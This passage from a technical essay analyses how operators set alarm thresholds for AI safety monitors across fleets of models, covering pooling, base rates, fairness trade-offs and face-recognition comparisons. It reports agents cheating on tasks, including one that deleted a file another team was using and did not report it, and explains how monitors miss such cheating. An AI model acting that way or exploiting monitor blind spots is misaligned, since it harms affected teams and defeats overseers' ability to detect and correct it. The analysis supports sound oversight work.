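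Khazem tested a standard 95% confidence bound that treats the pairs as independent. It should fail in 5% of samples, but in the worst case it failed in 55%. The median failure rate rose from 8% for samples of up to 30 objects to 42% for samples of 3,000 or more. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, so the bound tightens faster than the actual uncertainty shrinks. By Khazem's formula, if objects differ as much as the most varied ones in the study did at a 1% error rate, the 499,500 pairs provide only about as much information as 8,000 independent ones.

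Khazem's remedy assumes only that the objects, not the pairs, are exchangeable. It ranks a new pair against all possible pairs of its two objects and the stored objects, and it kept the average error rate at its target. The tests used images of products, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, so the lesson applies to transcripts only by analogy.

Transcripts have a simpler structure, since each gets its own score but may share a user, a task or a template with others. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, gives a formula for thresholds set on grouped data. If n cases come in groups of m, they are worth about

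n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between two members of a group in whether they reach the threshold. For example, 1,000 benign transcripts from 50 templates, 20 from each, with ρ = 0.2, are worth 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208 independent transcripts. If ρ stays the same, collecting more transcripts from the same templates can never raise this above 250, whereas doubling the number of templates doubles it.

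The average guarantee can also fail if all 20 transcripts from a template get the same score. The tenth-highest score is then the score of the highest-scoring template, and the true rate for transcripts from new templates averages 1/51, or about 2%, which is twice the target.

The correlation between scores is a poor substitute for ρ. On a set of reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph, Noonan estimated a score correlation of about zero but a ρ of 0.064 at the 90th percentile. The value of ρ also depends on the threshold. In another collection, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent sentences for a threshold at the median and to 621 for one at the 95th percentile. Noonan did not measure the 99th percentile, where a 1% threshold lies.

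An operator can estimate the effect by counting how many transcripts in each group reach the threshold and comparing the variance of these counts with the variance expected from independent cases. The estimate is rough with only ten transcripts above the threshold, but eight of the ten sharing a template would be a clear warning. For the 299-case test, it is safest to use 299 different tasks from different users, with one transcript from each.

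### Partial pooling across models

A new model may have only 200 benign transcripts, too few for a guaranteed 1% threshold. The operator could borrow information from other models by taking a weighted average of the model's own threshold and the average threshold of the fleet:

T = w · T_own + (1 − w) · T_fleet, with w = a / (a + v).

Here a is the variance of the correct thresholds across models, and v is the variance that sampling adds to one model's own threshold. This is partial pooling, the same compromise that gives small cohorts smaller corrections in the section on speaker recognition.

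Suppose a fleet has 20 models with 200 benign transcripts each, and benign scores have a standard deviation of 1. A 1% threshold estimated from one model's transcripts alone is then typically off by about 0.26. If the correct thresholds differ between models with a standard deviation of 0.15, pooling gives the model's own threshold a weight w of 0.24 and reduces the typical error to about 0.14. Without pooling, the operator would need about 700 transcripts per model to do as well. With 5,000 transcripts per model, w would be 0.89 and pooling would change little. The pooled threshold has no conformal or Neyman–Pearson guarantee for any individual model.

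Suppose one of the 20 models is the updated model from the first section, whose correct threshold is 3.29, and the correct threshold for the others is 2.33. Ignoring sampling error, the fleet average is 2.37 and the formula gives the unusual model a threshold of 2.60. That model's false-positive rate is then 4.0%, but the rate across the whole fleet is 1.1%, so an operator who saw only the overall rate would not notice the problem. If the operator re-estimates a with this model included, w rises to about 0.5 for every model, and the unusual model's false-positive rate is still about 2.7%.

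Before pooling, the operator can count how many of each model's 200 transcripts reach the fleet threshold. A typical model has about two. Investigating every model with eight or more would lead to a needless investigation in about 2% of 20-model fleets, and would catch the unusual model about 90% of the time. The small samples that make pooling attractive also make outliers hard to detect, so this rule would catch a model with a true rate of 3% only about a quarter of the time.

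Gao found that false alarms were similarly concentrated in one group of tasks. A monitor that used only visible text flagged 2 of 75 benign cases, or 2.7%, well within its 5% limit. Both came from the 14 cases that involved the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. With so few cases, the true rate for Slack could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

Pooling is safest for models whose benign scores are already known to be similar, such as versions that differ only by the later post-training steps Shire and Kim tested. Across all the updates they tested, false-positive rates changed by such different amounts that an average would be accurate for few of the models.

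## Shared or separate thresholds across a fleet

An operator with plenty of benign examples can set each model's threshold precisely, but still has to decide whether all models should have the same raw score, false-positive rate, or probability of harm at the threshold. The choice matters most when harm is much more common on some models than on others.

### Three policies

Using one raw threshold for every model is the simplest policy, and it works if all the models' scores are on the same scale. Face recognition shows how badly it can fail otherwise. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), lists the scores that four algorithms gave a pair of photographs of John Lennon. One algorithm gave them 6,804. Another, from 2025, gave them 0.41, which is a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score as high. A third, from 2014, gave them 0.56,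 which is a failed match because about one such pair in 500 scores as high.

Under the second policy, each model gets its own threshold, set so that a fixed share of its benign cases, such as 1%, reach it. Harmless users then face the same risk of a false alarm whichever model they use, and the operator needs only benign cases to set the thresholds.

The third policy sets each model's threshold at the score where a case has a fixed chance of being harmful, such as 10%. This requires the likelihood ratio of each score and the base rate of harmful cases for each model, so it also needs harmful examples and an audit of the traffic.

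Suppose two models, A and B, each handle 100,000 cases. On both, benign scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(3,1), but the base rate is 0.001 on A and 0.02 on B. A raw threshold of 2.326 gives 1% false positives and 75% detection on both models, so the first two policies give the same results. They would give different results if an update shifted and stretched B's scores, as in the first section's example.

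Even with identical scores, the base rates alone mean that 7% of alarms are right on A and 60% on B.

### Why the models can't match on everything

Let p be the base rate, FPR the false-positive rate, D the detection rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of alarms that are right. In N cases, the monitor raises N·p·D correct alarms and N·(1 − p)·FPR false ones, so

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p·D / [(1 − p)·FPR].

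Solving for the false-positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × D.

If two models have the same PPV and the same detection rate, their false-positive rates must differ by a factor equal to the ratio of their base-rate odds, p/(1 − p). For A and B, that ratio is 20.4. An operator who wants 75% detection and a PPV of 60% on both therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 1% on B and 0.05% on A. The example monitor can't meet this target on A, because detecting 75% of harmful cases means flagging 1% of benign ones. To meet it, harmful scores on A would have to average 3.97 instead of 3.

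The only exceptions are a monitor that never raises a false alarm and one that never catches anything.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, in a study of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that high-risk ratings were correct roughly equally often for both groups. The identity shows how both statements can be true when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

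Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 that doesn't involve a threshold. Suppose a score is a calibrated probability on each model, and let x be its average over benign cases and y its average over harmful ones. Calibration means that the average over all cases equals the base rate, so

p = (1 − p)·x + p·y, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If harmful cases average 50% on both models, benign cases must average 0.05% on A and 1.02% on B. Both averages can match across the models only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Publishing probabilities instead of alarms therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

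The fairness literature is about people, who can reasonably object to facing a higher risk of wrong accusation because of their group. An AI model has no such claim, but its users do. If B has a higher false-positive rate, its harmless users have more requests blocked because other people misuse the same model.

### The most harm caught for a fixed number of false alarms

At a threshold of 2.326 on both models, the monitor raises 1,979 false alarms and catches 1,575 of the 2,100 harmful cases. The operator can catch more harmful cases without adding false alarms by raising the threshold on A and lowering it on B.

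To see why, suppose the operator lowers model i's threshold from t by a tiny amount δ. Let n be the model's number of cases, h(t) the density of harmful scores at t, and b(t) the density of benign ones. The monitor then catches n·p·h(t)·δ more harmful cases and raises n·(1 − p)·b(t)·δ more false alarms. The number of extra catches per extra false alarm is

p/(1 − p) × h(t)/b(t),

which is the odds that a case scoring exactly t is harmful. The amount of traffic, n, cancels out.

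At 2.326, the odds of harm are about 1 to 84 on A and 1 to 4 on B. Raising A's threshold enough to avoid 84 false alarms loses one correct alarm, while lowering B's enough to add 84 false alarms gains about 20 correct ones. Adjustments like this help until the odds of harm at the two thresholds are equal. Those thresholds are the best ones, provided that higher scores are always stronger evidence of harm.

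In this example, the likelihood ratio is exp(3t − 4.5), so the condition is

exp(3t_A − 4.5) × 0.001/0.999 = exp(3t_B − 4.5) × 0.02/0.98,

which gives t_A − t_B = ⅓ log 20.4 ≈ 1.005. Of all the pairs of thresholds that far apart, 3.08 and 2.07 produce the same 1,979 false alarms as before.

| | A, same threshold | B, same threshold | A, equal odds | B, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.326 | 2.326 | 3.08 | 2.07 |
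| Probability of harm at the threshold | 1.2% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 999 | 980 | 104 | 1,875 |
| Harmful cases caught | 75 of 100 | 1,500 of 2,000 | 47 of 100 | 1,647 of 2,000 |
| Alarms that are right | 7% | 60% | 31% | 47% |

The new thresholds catch 1,694 harmful cases, 119 (about 7.6%) more than before. Detection on A falls from 75% to 47%, and benign cases on B are now 18 times as likely to raise an alarm as those on A.

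This is the third policy, equal probability of harm at the threshold. If the operator converts every score to a calibrated probability, the whole fleet needs only one threshold, 10%. On the raw scale, the same policy requires separate thresholds, so whether a fleet "shares" a threshold depends on the scale. By the Bayes threshold formula from the section on likelihood ratios, a 10% threshold also implies that the operator treats a miss as about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

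The share of alarms that are correct still differs between the models, because it also counts cases far above the threshold. To make the shares equal with the same total number of false alarms, an operator would need thresholds of about 3.33 and 2.06. About 46% of alarms on each model would then be correct, and the monitor would catch 1,690 harmful cases, only a few below the maximum. But detection on A would fall further, to 37%.

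### Severity, minimum detection and attackers who move

The total of 1,694 counts every harmful case equally. An operator may not accept that if A is an agent with access to a company's production systems and B is a chatbot that people mostly provoke into insults. The operator can instead multiply each model's odds of harm by a severity weight and make the weighted odds equal. If a harmful case on A counts as much as five on B, the thresholds become 2.62 for A and 2.15 for B. Detection is then 65% on A and 80% on B, and the monitor catches 25 fewer cases in total than with equal weights. If a case on A counts as much as 20.4 on B, the weights exactly cancel the difference in base rates, and both thresholds return to 2.326.

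The operator can also respond by requiring a minimum detection rate, say 70%, on every model. The threshold on A can then be at most 2.48. At that threshold A produces 664 false alarms, which leaves about 1,315 of the allowed false alarms for B and sets B's threshold at 2.21. The monitor catches 1,638 cases, 55 fewer than the maximum but 64 more than with the same threshold on both. Requiring this minimum implicitly weights cases by severity, because these thresholds would be the best ones if a harmful case on A were about nine times as bad as one on B. Calculating the implied weight helps the operator check whether they agree with it.

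Minimum detection rates also protect against errors in the estimated base rates, which come from audits that may find only a handful of harmful cases. If the estimate for A is off by a factor of three, the best gap between the thresholds is off by about 0.37.

The calculation also treats the base rates as fixed, but attackers can choose which model to use. If they learn that the monitor on A misses more than half of harmful requests, some will switch from B to A. Each attack that moves has a 47% chance of detection instead of 82%, so once about 336 of B's 2,000 attacks have moved, the unequal thresholds no longer have any advantage. With the same threshold on both models, an attacker gains nothing by moving. This is a reason to keep the thresholds fairly close where users cause the harm and can easily switch models. The reason is weaker when the model itself starts the misbehaviour.

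Base rates also affect which monitor to use. Hu compared moderators by their expected loss, (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × λ × miss rate, where p is the base rate and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. With λ = 10, the moderator with the lowest loss was OLMo-2-7B at a base rate of 1%, Qwen2.5-32B at 5% to 25%, and Gemma-2-9B at 50%. A fleet could therefore use different monitors on its safer and riskier models. At the 1% base rate, however, OLMo's loss is about 0.15 per case, which is worse than the 0.10 for a monitor that never raises an alarm. OLMo flags nearly a tenth of benign items at its default setting, so it would need a stricter threshold to be worth running on such traffic.

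### Normalization that erases real differences

Some models misbehave more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent freeing up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. These scenarios give agents something to gain by cheating, so the rates in everyday work may be quite different.

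An operator who normalizes each model's scores by all of that model's own traffic can hide differences in how often the models cheat. The simplest version flags the top 1% of each model's runs. If a model cheats in 628 of 1,000 runs, even a perfect monitor could flag only ten of those 628, or 1.6%. If a model cheats in eight of 1,000 runs, the monitor would have to flag at least two honest ones.

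Rescaling by each model's mean and standard deviation can even reverse the order of the models, so that the one that cheats more is flagged less often. Suppose a monitor's scores follow N(0,1) for honest runs and N(3,1) for cheating ones, whichever model produced them. For the model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, the scores have an overall mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1.04. For the model that cheats in 62.8%, the mean is 1.88 and the standard deviation is 1.76. A normalized threshold of 2.326 therefore corresponds to a raw threshold of 2.43 for the first model and 5.98 for the second.

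| Share of runs with cheating | Alarms per 1,000 runs, normalized by all runs | Alarms per 1,000 runs, normalized by honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 13 (6 correct) | 16 (6 correct) |
| 62.8% | 1 (1 correct) | 475 (471 correct) |

When each model's scores are normalized against all of its own runs, the model that cheats almost 80 times as often raises fewer alarms, because cheating is its usual behaviour and another case doesn't stand out.

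The effect is smaller but still harmful when misbehaviour is rarer. For models A and B in the main example, normalizing by all traffic puts the thresholds at 2.34 and 2.58. Detection stays near 75% on A but drops to 66% on B. The policy that catches the most harm instead lowers B's threshold to 2.07.

Normalizing by honest runs avoids this, which is why the cohorts described earlier contain only known-benign transcripts. But if 5% of the runs in such a cohort contain cheating that no one noticed, detection falls from 75% to about 53% when the operator sets the threshold from the mean and standard deviation, and to about 20% when the operator sets it at the top 1% of scores. The second method does worse because the cheating runs fill nearly all of that top 1%.

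Shire and Kim tested the worst case on their probes by planting ten harmful prompts, the ones the probe scored highest after the update, in a stored benign set of 1,000. When they re-set the threshold on this set for 1% false positives, the probe flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, because the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Somebody therefore has to check the highest-scoring prompts in a benign cohort by hand, especially for a model that misbehaves often.

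### Harm that benign scores can't reveal

A benign cohort contains no information about the detection rate, however large or clean it is. Suppose two models have benign scores that follow N(0,1), but harmful scores follow N(3,1) on the first and N(1,1) on the second. The operator sets a threshold of 2.326 on both and measures 1% false positives on both. The monitor detects 75% of harmful cases on the first model and 9% on the second.

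Counting alarms on live traffic doesn't settle the matter either. The share of cases that raise an alarm is

r = p·D + (1 − p)·FPR,

which has two unknowns, p and D, even when the false-positive rate is known. If 5% of a model's runs raise an alarm and the false-positive rate is 1%, the base rate could be 5.4% with a detection rate of 75%, or 11.1% with a detection rate of 37%. The operator who knows D from labelled test cases can solve for the base rate:

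p = (r − FPR) / (D − FPR).

Labelled harmful cases thus provide the detection rate, which is then used to calculate the base rate that the third policy requires. The formula assumes that the test cases are as hard to detect as the real ones, and its results are very uncertain when r is close to the false-positive rate.

Public evaluations of cheating face this problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' runs. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cases of cheating that people had found. AISI calls the resulting cheating rates lower bounds. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found in old evaluation transcripts. This removes false positives but doesn't recover the cases the tool missed, and NIST warns that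 its figures reflect what the tool detected and are not absolute measures of the models' behavior.

Lower bounds are hard to compare between models. If two models both cheat in 10% of runs and the monitor detects 80% of the cheating by one and 40% by the other, their measured rates will be 8% and 4%. The second model appears to cheat half as often because its cheating is harder to detect. An operator who then gives it a higher threshold because it seems safer will miss even more of its cheating.

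A modest number of labelled cases can reveal a large loss of detection. Suppose the operator keeps 30 independent harmful cases for each model, and investigates if 17 or fewer raise an alarm. If the true detection rate is 75%, the operator will investigate needlessly about 2% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the operator will investigate 82% of the time. Thirty cases are far too few to detect a fall of 5 percentage points.

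The cases also need to vary in both the kind of harm and the wording. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the public prompts for SAA, the suffix attack that some detectors missed entirely, all made the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A detector could do well on these prompts just by recognising that request, so the team built another 850 in the same style, each with a different request. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each attack family separately, at a low false-positive rate measured on realistic traffic. For a fleet, this means reporting a separate set of rates for each model. They also warn that detecting an attack prompt isn't the same as preventing harm, because the model might not have complied.

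### Face recognition at one threshold

Face recognition has the longest public record of how a shared threshold affects different groups. Its counterpart to a false alarm is a false match, in which the algorithm scores photographs of two different people above the threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) examined demographic differences using data that included people from 24 countries in seven regions, and NIST has continued to publish results since.

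NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page (table last updated 5 March 2025) sets a single threshold for each algorithm to give an overall false-match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It measures the rate separately for groups defined by sex, five age ranges and five regions of birth, comparing only people from the same group. For each algorithm, the table lists the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them. A fleet operator could publish the same columns with monitored models in place of groups.

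Grother's June 2026 presentation gives newer figures for one algorithm, from comparisons of men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold with a nominal false-match rate of 1 in 33,000. The false-match rate was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland, about 1 in 1,600 for pairs born in Vietnam, and about 1 in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana, which is more than 15 times the Polish rate. Pairs from different parts of the world often had rates near one in a million, so an average over all pairs would hide how often the algorithm confuses men from the same country.

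NIST explains that gaps in false-match rates arise when one group's similarity scores are shifted relative to another's, which can happen if the training images include too few people from that group. These gaps occur even with excellent photographs, so better cameras don't remove them. Missed matches, by contrast, depend strongly on image quality, which suffers when dark-skinned people are poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Equal false-match rates would therefore not guarantee equal miss rates.

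A border agency that wanted to equalise false matches across groups would need a different threshold for each group, so it would have to treat travellers differently by birthplace, age and sex. An AI operator has an easier choice. It always knows which model produced a case, and can give that model its own threshold without classifying anybody. The same problem arises, though, if the models serve different people. If one model handles mostly Polish conversations and another mostly Vietnamese ones, a difference between the models' false-positive rates means that the two groups of users also face different rates.

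### What AI companies publish about their thresholds

Little is publicly known about how AI companies choose thresholds for successive models. Shire and Kim note that Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind evaluated probes at a single threshold, chosen on validation data. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed with Gemini, but a test at one threshold doesn't show what happens to the threshold at the next release. Anthropic's rule for its classifiers, a flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat, would amount to equal false-positive rates if the company reapplied it to every new model. OpenAI's forecasts of how often each model will break its policies are estimates of base rates, which the third policy needs.

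Shire and Kim say their study assumes that a company would replace a model and leave the old probe and threshold in place. Their results show how much damage this could do, but not how often it happens.

A company could make its monitors much easier to compare by publishing three numbers for each release: the false-positive rate on a named set of benign traffic, the detection rate on labelled harmful cases, and the estimated base rate. Readers could then calculate what share of alarms are correct.
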